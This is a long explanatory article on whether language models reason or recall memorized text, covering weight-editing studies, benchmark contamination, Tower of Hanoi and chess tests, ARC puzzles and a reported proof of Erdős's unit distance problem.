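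Imagine nudging many weights at once in fixed proportions. Such a combination of changes is called a direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the nudge. Close to a minimum, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\varepsilon^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction. If $\kappa$ is large, a small nudge does a lot of damage. If it is near zero, the same nudge makes hardly any difference.

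Curvature tends to be high for a single memorized passage, because reciting it exactly depends on precise weight settings. Averaging over many passages reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their averages are 0.001 and 1, so the direction that serves a single memory looks almost flat compared with the widely shared one.

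The researchers used this reversal to edit OLMo-2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the signals entering each of the chosen weight matrices, along with the error signals on the output side.
2. They estimated the curvature from these records. An exact calculation would need a number for every pair of weights, so they used an approximation called K-FAC.
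3. They rewrote each matrix as a sum of components. Each component links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, and its estimated curvature is the product of a number for each pattern.
4. They ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The final edit changed two matrices in each of three of the model's 32 layers. The team chose the layers and the cut-off by trying different settings on passages the model was known to have memorized. After that, the method needed no list of passages to remove.

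### What the edit removed

Gülen (2025), in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*, reported that models lost 97% of their ability to recite training data, which is correct for one of the paper's two tests. In that test, given the first 64 tokens of a passage from the training text, the original model produced the next 48 exactly 99.9% of the time, and the edited model did so 3.4% of the time. In the other test, the model had to supply the last eight tokens of historical quotations, and its success rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, a loss of 84%.

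The researchers selected all of these passages because the model could recite them, so the 99.9% figure does not measure how much of its training data the model had memorized. The paper also does not claim to have erased the memorized text, which may return with further training. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average stretch that the edited model recited correctly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

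The edit affected other tasks to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score that the edited model kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would leave it just as uncertain) rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

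Reporting a score as a percentage of the original can understate damage when guessing earns marks. On a true-or-false test, where guessing scores about 50%, a model that drops from 80% to 76% keeps 95% of its original score but loses 13% of its advantage over guessing. One of the logic tests, on Boolean expressions, has true-or-false answers.

The paper's example of improved Boolean reasoning is also unconvincing. For "False or not (True) and False", the original model answered True and the edited model correctly answered False. But the edited model reached that answer through two mistakes that cancelled out. It evaluated "False or not (True)" as True instead of False, and it combined the parts in the wrong order.

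A simpler method, which ranks a matrix's components by size and needs no curvature data, removed nearly as much memorized text. It left exact recitation at 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations, and raised perplexity slightly less. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in a smaller model with about a billion weights, where it left exact recitation of the quotations at 28%, compared with 40% for the simpler method. Neither method was tuned on the quotations, yet both reduced their recitation, which is good evidence that many memorized passages depend on similar kinds of components.

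### Why arithmetic suffered more than logic

In one problem, the model had to add 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model could still plan the solution, writing the same working as the original up to "20 + 80 + 160", but it then gave 220 instead of 260. The edit had a similarly uneven effect on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where the model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

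Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many of the sums, or may calculate them with precise components that few other tasks use. Researchers can't tell which from the curvature ranking, because a component that matters to few passages gets a low average either way. Performance on logic puzzles probably survived because the puzzles rely more on abilities that nearly all text requires, such as keeping track of information in the prompt.

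The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found support the second explanation. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is highly specialized but doesn't store the answer to any particular sum, so removing it would damage arithmetic without removing a memorized sum.

The results for facts also suggest that the edit separates rarely used components from widely used ones. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Both kinds of fact have to be memorized, so an edit that simply removed memory should have sharply reduced accuracy on both.

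Goodfire connects the study with Karpathy's idea of a small "cognitive core". The result gives that idea only limited support. The edited model could still do logic after losing much of its memorized text, but developers would have to restore its arithmetic or supply a calculator. The edited matrices are also as large as before, so the study doesn't show that a smaller model could reason equally well.

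### Memories that depend on general procedures

One model in *Reason to Rote* was a four-layer transformer trained on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of which had been given random wrong answers. After about 4,000 training steps, it answered nearly all of the mislabelled sums correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers. It had learned to add before it memorized the wrong answers, which it began to give after step 5,000.

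In the finished model's third layer, the researchers could read off the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums, and the planted digit for about 10%. By the fourth layer these figures were about 0% and 100%.

Small changes to existing neurons made the model give memorized wrong answers instead of correct sums. For example, the training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. One neuron normally responded strongly to results between 7,000 and 9,000, but its activity on this sum fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity, the model mostly stopped giving the memorized wrong answers and still added new numbers correctly.

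An eight-layer model learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, it has to find that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. The researchers traced one circuit for correct answers to new questions and another for planted wrong answers that the model had memorized. A circuit is the set of connections that accounts for nearly all of a behaviour. The circuit for correct answers appeared to lie inside the one for memorized answers.

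The researchers then removed the signal for Drew from the model's internal activity. The model got substantially worse at recalling the planted answers, though its ability to answer new questions declined more. This suggests the model had not simply stored the wrong answer under the wording of the question, since it would not then have needed Drew to recall it.

This is strong evidence that memorization can build on a general procedure, but the setting favours that outcome. Every planted answer was to a type of question the model could already solve. A model can't work out a phone number before recalling it, so that kind of recall may share less with reasoning. The models were also tiny and answered without writing out their steps.

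### Using facts learned by rote

Facts a model has learned by rote can also become useful in new contexts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. They first trained a model repeatedly on each pair, joined by a meaningless marker. They then trained it on some of the same pairs with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

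Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 0.36 on ordinary test questions after the first stage. After one pass through 50 of the pairs with a single form of question, its accuracy reached 0.76 on facts left out of the second stage. All eight models in the study, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, improved in this way. Qwen could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

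More rote practice improved accuracy on new wordings even after recall was perfect. After six passes through facts about authors, the model completed every pair when it saw the marker. With those six passes, its accuracy on new wordings was 0.89 after the second stage, compared with 0.98 when the first stage lasted 20 passes. In another test, accuracy still reached about 0.76 when the second stage used only one author and one form of question.

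But the models had memorized who each person's mother was, not inferred it. They learned that the marker meant "mother" and used their existing language ability to recognize other wordings of the question. So the experiment shows models applying a general skill to memorized facts. It doesn't show that memorization produced a new problem-solving procedure, or whether the facts and the language skill are stored in the same weights.

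### A direction for reasoning

Another way to look for a separation is to compare a model's internal activity on different types of question. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the researchers averaged the activity for questions that call for reasoning and subtracted the average for questions that call for recall:

$$r = \overline{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \overline{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

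Here $h$ is a list of numbers describing the activity in one layer just before the model starts its answer. The difference $r$ gives the direction that separates the two groups.

Questions spread out gradually along this direction. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each exam question required, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the questions' positions in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B (a value of 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Programming problems, which need both remembered commands and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

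The direction might partly reflect the wording of the questions. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar lengths. A single direction separated the two types with 99.75% accuracy, but a simple program that used only the words in each question reached 96%. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the direction represents reasoning.

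The original study partly answers this objection, because its direction worked across several subjects and in both English and Chinese, and changing the models' activity along it improved their answers. But the researchers chose whether to push towards reasoning or recall based on the type of question, and they tuned the strength of the push. So the direction can influence performance, but a model may not normally use it to switch between reasoning and recall.

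Nabi also compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. A single direction still sorted the questions almost perfectly, but it had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged about 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space this large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so some of the original direction remained. Still, a direction that researchers find in one version of a model may not work well in the next.

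### Grokking and the knights-and-knaves study

The idea that memorization and general skill can develop together is older than these studies. In 2022, Power and colleagues gave the name "grokking" to a pattern they saw in small networks. The networks trained on part of a table of results, such as addition modulo 97, and got the remaining entries right only long after they had memorized the training entries. Wu and colleagues cite later research that explains this as a competition between memorization circuits and generalization circuits.

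Lack of space can't fully explain grokking. The clock table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries of about 6.6 bits each, or roughly 62,000 bits. At 0.8 bits per parameter, a network with 100,000 parameters could store all of it. A common explanation is that training also favours smaller weights, and a rule can give the same answers with smaller weights than a memorized table needs.

Morris and colleagues use "grokking" in a slightly different sense from the original experiments, where the training set stayed the same and generalization appeared over time. They compared models trained on different amounts of text and found that generalization began when the text exceeded the model's capacity.

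*Reason to Rote* found the opposite order, with addition learned first and memorization later, probably because 5% of the training sums had planted errors. In the clock experiments, either a memorized table or a rule could fit every training entry. In the addition experiment, the rule could fit only the correct sums, so the model had to memorize the incorrect ones to reduce its loss any further.

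The 2024 study of knights-and-knaves puzzles, *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, measured memorization in full-sized language models by changing the puzzles slightly. Its score was

$$\text{memorization score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus consistency, so a model that solves 90% of the training puzzles, and 60% of those after a change, scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. A high score means that the model solves many puzzles but often fails on close variants.

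Models with higher memorization scores also solved more new puzzles, but longer training could have increased both, so this doesn't prove that memorization helped. Wu's experiment is better evidence of cause because it varied the amount of rote practice and kept the later training the same. However, it tested access to stored facts, and logic puzzles require more than that.

### How far the results conflict

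Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions:

| Study | What it counted as memorization | What it counted as general skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merullo and colleagues | Exact recitation of training text | Success on logic tests and other tasks |
| *Reason to Rote* | Giving planted wrong answers | Correct answers to new sums and two-step questions |
| Wu and colleagues | Completing pairs of names after a meaningless marker | Recalling the same facts in new wordings |

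The first two studies can both be right if recall uses parts of the network that general skill also relies on, plus some extra parts. Removing the extra parts would stop recall and leave general skill mostly intact, as in Goodfire's edit. Disrupting the shared parts would damage both abilities, as happened when Du and colleagues removed the signal for Drew.

An experiment by Merullo and colleagues fits this account well. They trained an image classifier on pictures of which 10% had wrong labels, then removed the low-curvature components. The share of wrong labels it reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share of mislabeled pictures it identified correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The classifier had kept much of what it needed to identify these pictures correctly, even though it had memorized the wrong labels.

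General reasoning may also have some components of its own. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) identified components in Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models that mainly supported factual recall, and others that mainly supported reasoning. Disabling the recall components reduced factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling the reasoning components caused a similar drop in multi-step inference. This is evidence that reasoning does not happen entirely within the components used for recall. The modest drops also suggest that neither ability depended entirely on the components identified.

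The studies disagree more directly about arithmetic, which *Reason to Rote* treats as a general procedure and Goodfire places close to memorization. The difference in training may explain this. The small model was trained only on addition, so every training example relied on its machinery for addition. In OLMo-2, that machinery helps with only a small part of the text. The same procedure could therefore have high average curvature in a specialist model and low average curvature in a general one.

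### Do the results apply to frontier systems?

The limit on storage applies to models of any size, although larger models can memorize a larger share of their training text. By Morris's estimate, a trillion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens could store about 0.24 bits per token. That is 125 times as much as the 8-billion-parameter model, but still far below the roughly 4 bits needed to store unfamiliar text exactly.

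The overlap between memorization and general skill probably extends to frontier models, since training favors reuse at any scale, but its size could be very different. *Reason to Rote* used networks with four and eight layers, and the largest model in Wu's study had only 14 billion parameters. Goodfire's percentages are even less likely to carry over, because they depend on which layers the team edited and how much it removed. Goodfire also leaves open where advanced mathematics would fall in more capable models.

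A model that reasons at length and writes out each step of a calculation, or uses a calculator, may depend less on the fragile arithmetic components that the edit removed. Reinforcement learning may also reorganize a model's internal activity, as it did in Nabi's comparison. Outside researchers can't inspect or edit the weights of closed frontier models, so they have to judge those models largely by how they handle unfamiliar problems.

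## What happens when models face problems they cannot have memorized?

Language models usually do worse on problems they cannot have memorized, but the best models still solve many of them. Success reveals more on some types of problems than on others. Changing the wording or size of a known problem gives the weakest test, because the model may have memorized the method. A newly written problem is a stronger test because its answer isn't in the training data, although similar problems may be. A problem that nobody has solved is the strongest test.

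### Contaminated and reworded tests

Contamination can make a useless training method look effective. In 2025, researchers reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training barely improved Llama models' scores.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right final answer for 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of newer problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, so it had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500 in training.

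Random rewards can strengthen memorized answers because a safeguard in the training algorithm discourages updates that move a token's probability more than 20% above or below its old value. If the old value is 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes in the two directions roughly cancel out. If the old value is 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the probability tends to rise. A memorized answer consists mostly of high-probability tokens, so random rewards make the model more likely to give it.

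The researchers then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards did not reliably improve its performance, while correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. So contamination had inflated the gains from random and wrong rewards, but the model could still learn from correct ones. The comparison with competition problems is imperfect because evaluating a long expression takes less insight than solving a competition problem, and the arithmetic training gave partial credit for close answers.

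Another way to look for contamination is to compare scores on tests from different years. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) noted that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition. Human contestants did better in 2025, so the problems were probably not harder. The models' lower scores suggest that some of the 2024 problems had leaked into their training data.

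Rewording questions gives less clear results. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 100 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and had GPT-4o rewrite them. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 61.5% on the original questions and 56.4% on paraphrases. They averaged 54.5% when the new version described a key person or thing instead of naming it. If the rewording removed all recall and changed nothing else, the toy model of test scores would put the share of questions solved by recall at

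$$r = \frac{0.615 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.15$$

That is a rough estimate at best. A question that describes the French Revolution instead of naming it takes an extra step to answer, so some of the drop may come from the added difficulty. Another table in the paper gives the average drop as 11.5 points instead of 7.0, and GPT-4o did better on the paraphrases than on the originals.

The paper also reports signs of memorization for 72.5% of a larger sample of 513 questions. But one of its tests counted a question as contaminated if the model could fill in a single missing word, which a fluent reader can often do without having seen the text. The evidence from a web search is more solid: it found substantial parts of 13.8% of the questions with their correct answers. This shows that those questions were available to copy, but not that any particular model had memorized them. All six models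 are now well behind the frontier.

An older approach changes the rules of a problem instead of its wording. In 2023, *Reasoning or Reciting?* reported that GPT-4 was much worse at two-digit addition in base 9 than in base 10, which suggested that the model's skill depended partly on familiar sums. The result is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is long out of date and developers can easily generate training exercises in any base.

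### Longer versions of a familiar puzzle

Making a known puzzle longer leaves the method unchanged, but makes it less likely that the model has memorized the whole answer. The Apple study did this with the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move $n$ disks, one moves the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other $n-1$ on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

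$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, 10 disks take 1,023 and 15 disks take 32,767. The rule stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

Shojaee and colleagues asked models for the full list of moves, with 25 attempts at each size. On the easiest puzzles, models without extended reasoning did at least as well as those with it. Reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles got larger. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but its reasoning contained almost no correct solutions with eight or more. Models also wrote less reasoning as puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had room to write more.

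Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. The models' main difficulty was therefore in carrying out the method, not in discovering it.

Errors compound over many moves, as they do with carries in long sums. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability $p^{M(n)}$. The table shows this probability for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right, along with the length of the answer at about ten tokens per move.

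| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

A steep fall in accuracy is therefore compatible with a model that can apply the general procedure but makes occasional errors. But occasional errors don't fully explain Apple's results. At a constant error rate per move, a model that was nearly perfect with five disks should still have solved most eight-disk puzzles, and Claude did far worse. Its first error should also have come at about the same point on average with 10 disks as with 12, but it came after move 100 with 10 disks and before move 50 with 12.

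### Output limits and impossible puzzles

One early objection was that the models had run out of tokens. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that listing every move for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, but Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were limited to 64,000. Failures on the largest puzzles are therefore not evidence about the models' reasoning. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, when they still had plenty of tokens left.

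He attributes those earlier failures to models cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain incomplete lists, but not wrong moves near the beginning of a list.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the 15-disk solution. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the algorithm. It's weaker evidence that they could have worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook programming exercise and they may have recalled the program. Executing an algorithm reliably also matters in its own right, as Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*.

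A second objection was that Apple had included unsolvable versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, and counted the models' failures on them as errors. In this puzzle, pairs of clients and bodyguards have to cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be near someone else's bodyguard unless their own is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat that holds $k$ people, where $k$ is at most 3, can take at most $2k-1$ pairs across. Apple used a boat for three in the larger puzzles, so the limit was five pairs, but it also tested larger groups.

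This was a serious mistake, but it doesn't affect the smaller puzzles. Claude failed to solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and its moves were valid only up to about the fourth. Yet it could complete 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions are rarer online, so the model was trained on fewer examples. River Crossing may instead be harder for a solver without a ready-made method, because it requires looking ahead, while a simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

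### Do newer models still fail on long puzzles?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in older models. He claimed that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue" and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of GPT-5.5 or a later OpenAI model on Apple's puzzles, so his claim remains unconfirmed.

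Tests of slightly earlier models give mixed results. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain level of difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Models that improved on one family of puzzles did not necessarily improve on others.

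Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics, arguing that accuracy should decline gradually if the models were reasoning algorithmically. This inference is doubtful for the Tower of Hanoi, because the formula the paper gives for compounding errors predicts a sharp drop even when a model applies the right algorithm with a small, constant error rate. The paper also defines the point of collapse as the point where accuracy falls fastest, so any decline, even a gradual one, would have a point of collapse. The lack of improvement across puzzle families is better evidence that the models' skills are narrow.

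By contrast, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at block-stacking problems. These models wrote more reasoning in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models in Apple's study wrote less near the point of failure. So not all reasoning models cut back in this way, though block-stacking is only one type of puzzle.

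Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that newer models can handle longer problems. He calls the limit on problem length a model's "inference horizon", and he thinks that training on more examples has usually extended it without teaching the model the underlying algorithm. Researchers could test this by training models on puzzles up to a certain length and measuring how quickly accuracy declines beyond it. Outsiders can't run this test on frontier models because they don't know what lengths the training data contained.

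### Chess positions from familiar to random

Chess makes it possible to vary familiarity without knowing a model's training data. Every game begins from the same position, but there are around $10^{43}$ legal positions, so players can reach new ones after only a few moves. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, created 500 positions at each of three levels:

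- Familiar positions came from standard openings and appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- Less familiar positions came from playing ten random legal moves for each side, and none appeared in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess engine then measured how much the chosen move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move.

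The researchers tested GPT-5 with both minimal and moderate reasoning. They asked for every move in two notations and got similar results. The table shows results for the notation that gives a move's starting and ending squares. Most of the later figures come from the main analysis, which used standard chess notation, so they differ somewhat from what the table implies.

| Positions | Legal moves, minimal reasoning | Legal moves, moderate reasoning | Average loss, minimal reasoning | Average loss, moderate reasoning |
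| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 97.0% | 100% | 56 | 9 |
| Less familiar | 79.0% | 100% | 441 | 70 |
| Unfamiliar | 35.0% | 87.6% | 838 | 287 |

Without extended reasoning, the models played much worse as positions became less familiar. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played no better than chance in the unfamiliar positions, even when the researchers ignored illegal moves and compared the remaining moves with random legal ones. In the familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost only about a quarter as much as random ones.

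Models from other companies showed the same pattern. With reasoning set to the minimum, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 52% of the unfamiliar positions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72%. Many of Claude's answers hit a length limit, but its illegal-move rate was still 54% without those answers.

Newer GPT models improved mainly on familiar chess positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, average loss fell by 70% in familiar positions but only 6% in unfamiliar ones. This weakens the argument that better chess play is a sign of growing fluid intelligence, at least for models that answer without extended reasoning.

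### How much reasoning helped at chess

Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 72% across the three sets. The reduction was 77% in familiar positions, 85% in less familiar ones and 65% in unfamiliar ones. The model used roughly 17,000 tokens on unfamiliar positions, compared with 3,400 on familiar ones.

Pleiss and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. They point out that each token of reasoning brought a smaller percentage improvement in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones. With extended reasoning, the ratio of the loss in unfamiliar positions to the loss in familiar ones also rose from about 16 to about 25.

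That conclusion is too strong. The ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions was already close to zero, while the largest absolute improvement came in the unfamiliar positions. Some of the gap also reflects harder positions. Leela Chess Zero, a specialist program that learned by playing against itself, had average losses ranging from 4 to 54 across the three sets, a roughly 14-fold difference. Better recall of known positions also seems unlikely to have raised the share of legal moves on random boards from 35% to 88%. More likely, reasoning let the model apply the rules step by step.

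Illegal moves are better evidence than weak ones, because positions vary in strategic difficulty but the rules stay the same. The random positions did make the rules harder to follow in one respect, because the player's king was under attack, or in check, in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check may make only moves that end it. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check and in about 1% of the others. Its remaining illegal moves were therefore largely failures to notice or answer a check.

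Checks don't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% in the less familiar positions to 52% in the unfamiliar ones even when it was not in check. But the text describing an unusual board is also unusual, and the study did not test whether models would do better with a different description. It also did not have people play the same positions. The results are consistent with models having some general chess skill that they can use only by reasoning at length and that is much less reliable than their knowledge of openings.

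### ARC puzzles and games

Unlike chess, where new positions follow the same rules, Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks give each puzzle its own rule. ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids of the first version but made the rules harder. By 2026, the best models solved about 80% of its puzzles, close to human performance, usually for one to several dollars per puzzle. GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 per puzzle at its highest reasoning setting.

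Some of this success may come from practice with the format. Gemini 3 Deep Think matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's usual display does, although its input did not mention those colours. Knowing the colour code does not reveal a puzzle's answer, but a model that has seen many ARC puzzles may also have learned which rules are worth trying, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or counting the shapes. It could then solve a new puzzle with a familiar template.

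The games in ARC-AGI-3 make such practice less directly useful, because the player has to discover the rules and goals. People can solve all of the games. Models scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% when ARC Prize tested it in July, and GPT-6 Astra did much better in September.

Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses on the same day. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it keeps from earlier turns. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and so is the one to use for comparisons. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier turns.

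The gap of 37 percentage points suggests that Astra often failed with the Standard harness because it lost track of what it had already worked out. This limits a system that has to act alone, but a developer can evidently fix much of the problem with better software. The gap is not evidence of memorized solutions, because the underlying model was the same.

A model can answer a new puzzle correctly using the wrong rule. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on visual analogy puzzles. The models did very well, but they often relied on what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

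Suppose a puzzle asks the solver to keep the largest shape and delete the others, and the largest shape always happens to have the highest colour number. A model that keeps the shape with the highest number will be right until a smaller shape has that number. The model learned a rule rather than memorizing the answers, but the rule is narrower than the one the puzzle's designer intended.

Researchers can use control experiments to look for shortcuts. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes an AI system that did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when researchers removed the diagrams, because the words in the questions were associated with the correct answers. For visual puzzles, researchers could similarly change features irrelevant to the rule, such as the colour numbers, and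 check whether the model's answers change.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody has written, but someone has to check that the proof is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Finding overlooked papers is useful to mathematicians, but it doesn't show that a model can prove something new.

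A result from May 2026 is much stronger evidence of general skill. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a flat surface. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which gives three pairs, and four points can give five. The hard part is finding how quickly the maximum grows as $n$ becomes large.

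The mathematician Steven Strogatz, who discussed the proof with Mitchell, said it joined two areas of mathematics in a way that people had not really tried before. No earlier solution existed, so the model could not have recalled one verbatim or made small changes to it. The model is also unlikely to have followed a single template, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades with the standard methods.

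The model could still have combined techniques it had memorized separately. Strogatz suggests that this might be relatively easy for a system that can draw on almost all of the literature and try many connections. Kambhampati similarly thinks that reasoning models in general combine steps that resemble the reasoning in their training data, and that they do well in mathematics and programming partly because automatic checks can provide a clear training signal.

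Combining known techniques can still be reasoning. Human mathematicians also build most proofs from existing ideas, and Mitchell considers it creative to combine two unexpected ideas successfully. The unit distance proof even seems to meet Chollet's stricter standard for reasoning, under which a new program can consist of old pieces as long as the model found the combination itself.

It is less clear how far the skill extends. Mitchell doubts that "transfer" has a clear meaning for a model that has trained on nearly all published mathematics. A model that uses one branch of mathematics to solve a problem in another has connected two fields it trained on extensively. This does not show that it could learn an unfamiliar field from a few examples, which is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence.

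### Counting the failed attempts

A single proof also doesn't reveal how often the model fails. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $k = 1{,}000$, this is about 63%. A company could therefore announce an impressive proof from a model that fails 999 times out of 1,000. The same applies if it tries a thousand different problems once each and announces only the successes. Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved the unit distance problem "in one shot", but that does not show how many other problems OpenAI had tried.

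Many failed attempts would make the model less reliable, but they would not make the proof a lucky guess. Suppose a proof requires 100 choices, each between two plausible options. There are then $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible paths, so even a billion random attempts would almost certainly miss the right one. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts must therefore be very good at choosing promising steps.

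A model that can identify its own correct proof is also doing more than one that leaves a mathematician to search through a thousand candidates. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote a program that combined mathematical ideas and produced hundreds of results. Mitchell recalls that most were junk and that a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Bubeck says that OpenAI's model relied on its own chain of thought rather than on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

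Mitchell says she doesn't know how many wrong paths the model explored or how it recognized the right one. OpenAI published a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can check the proof but can't reconstruct the search from this summary. To estimate the model's success rate, they would need a list of problems chosen in advance, the number of attempts at each, and a record of the failures.

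## Is a model's written reasoning evidence that it reasons?

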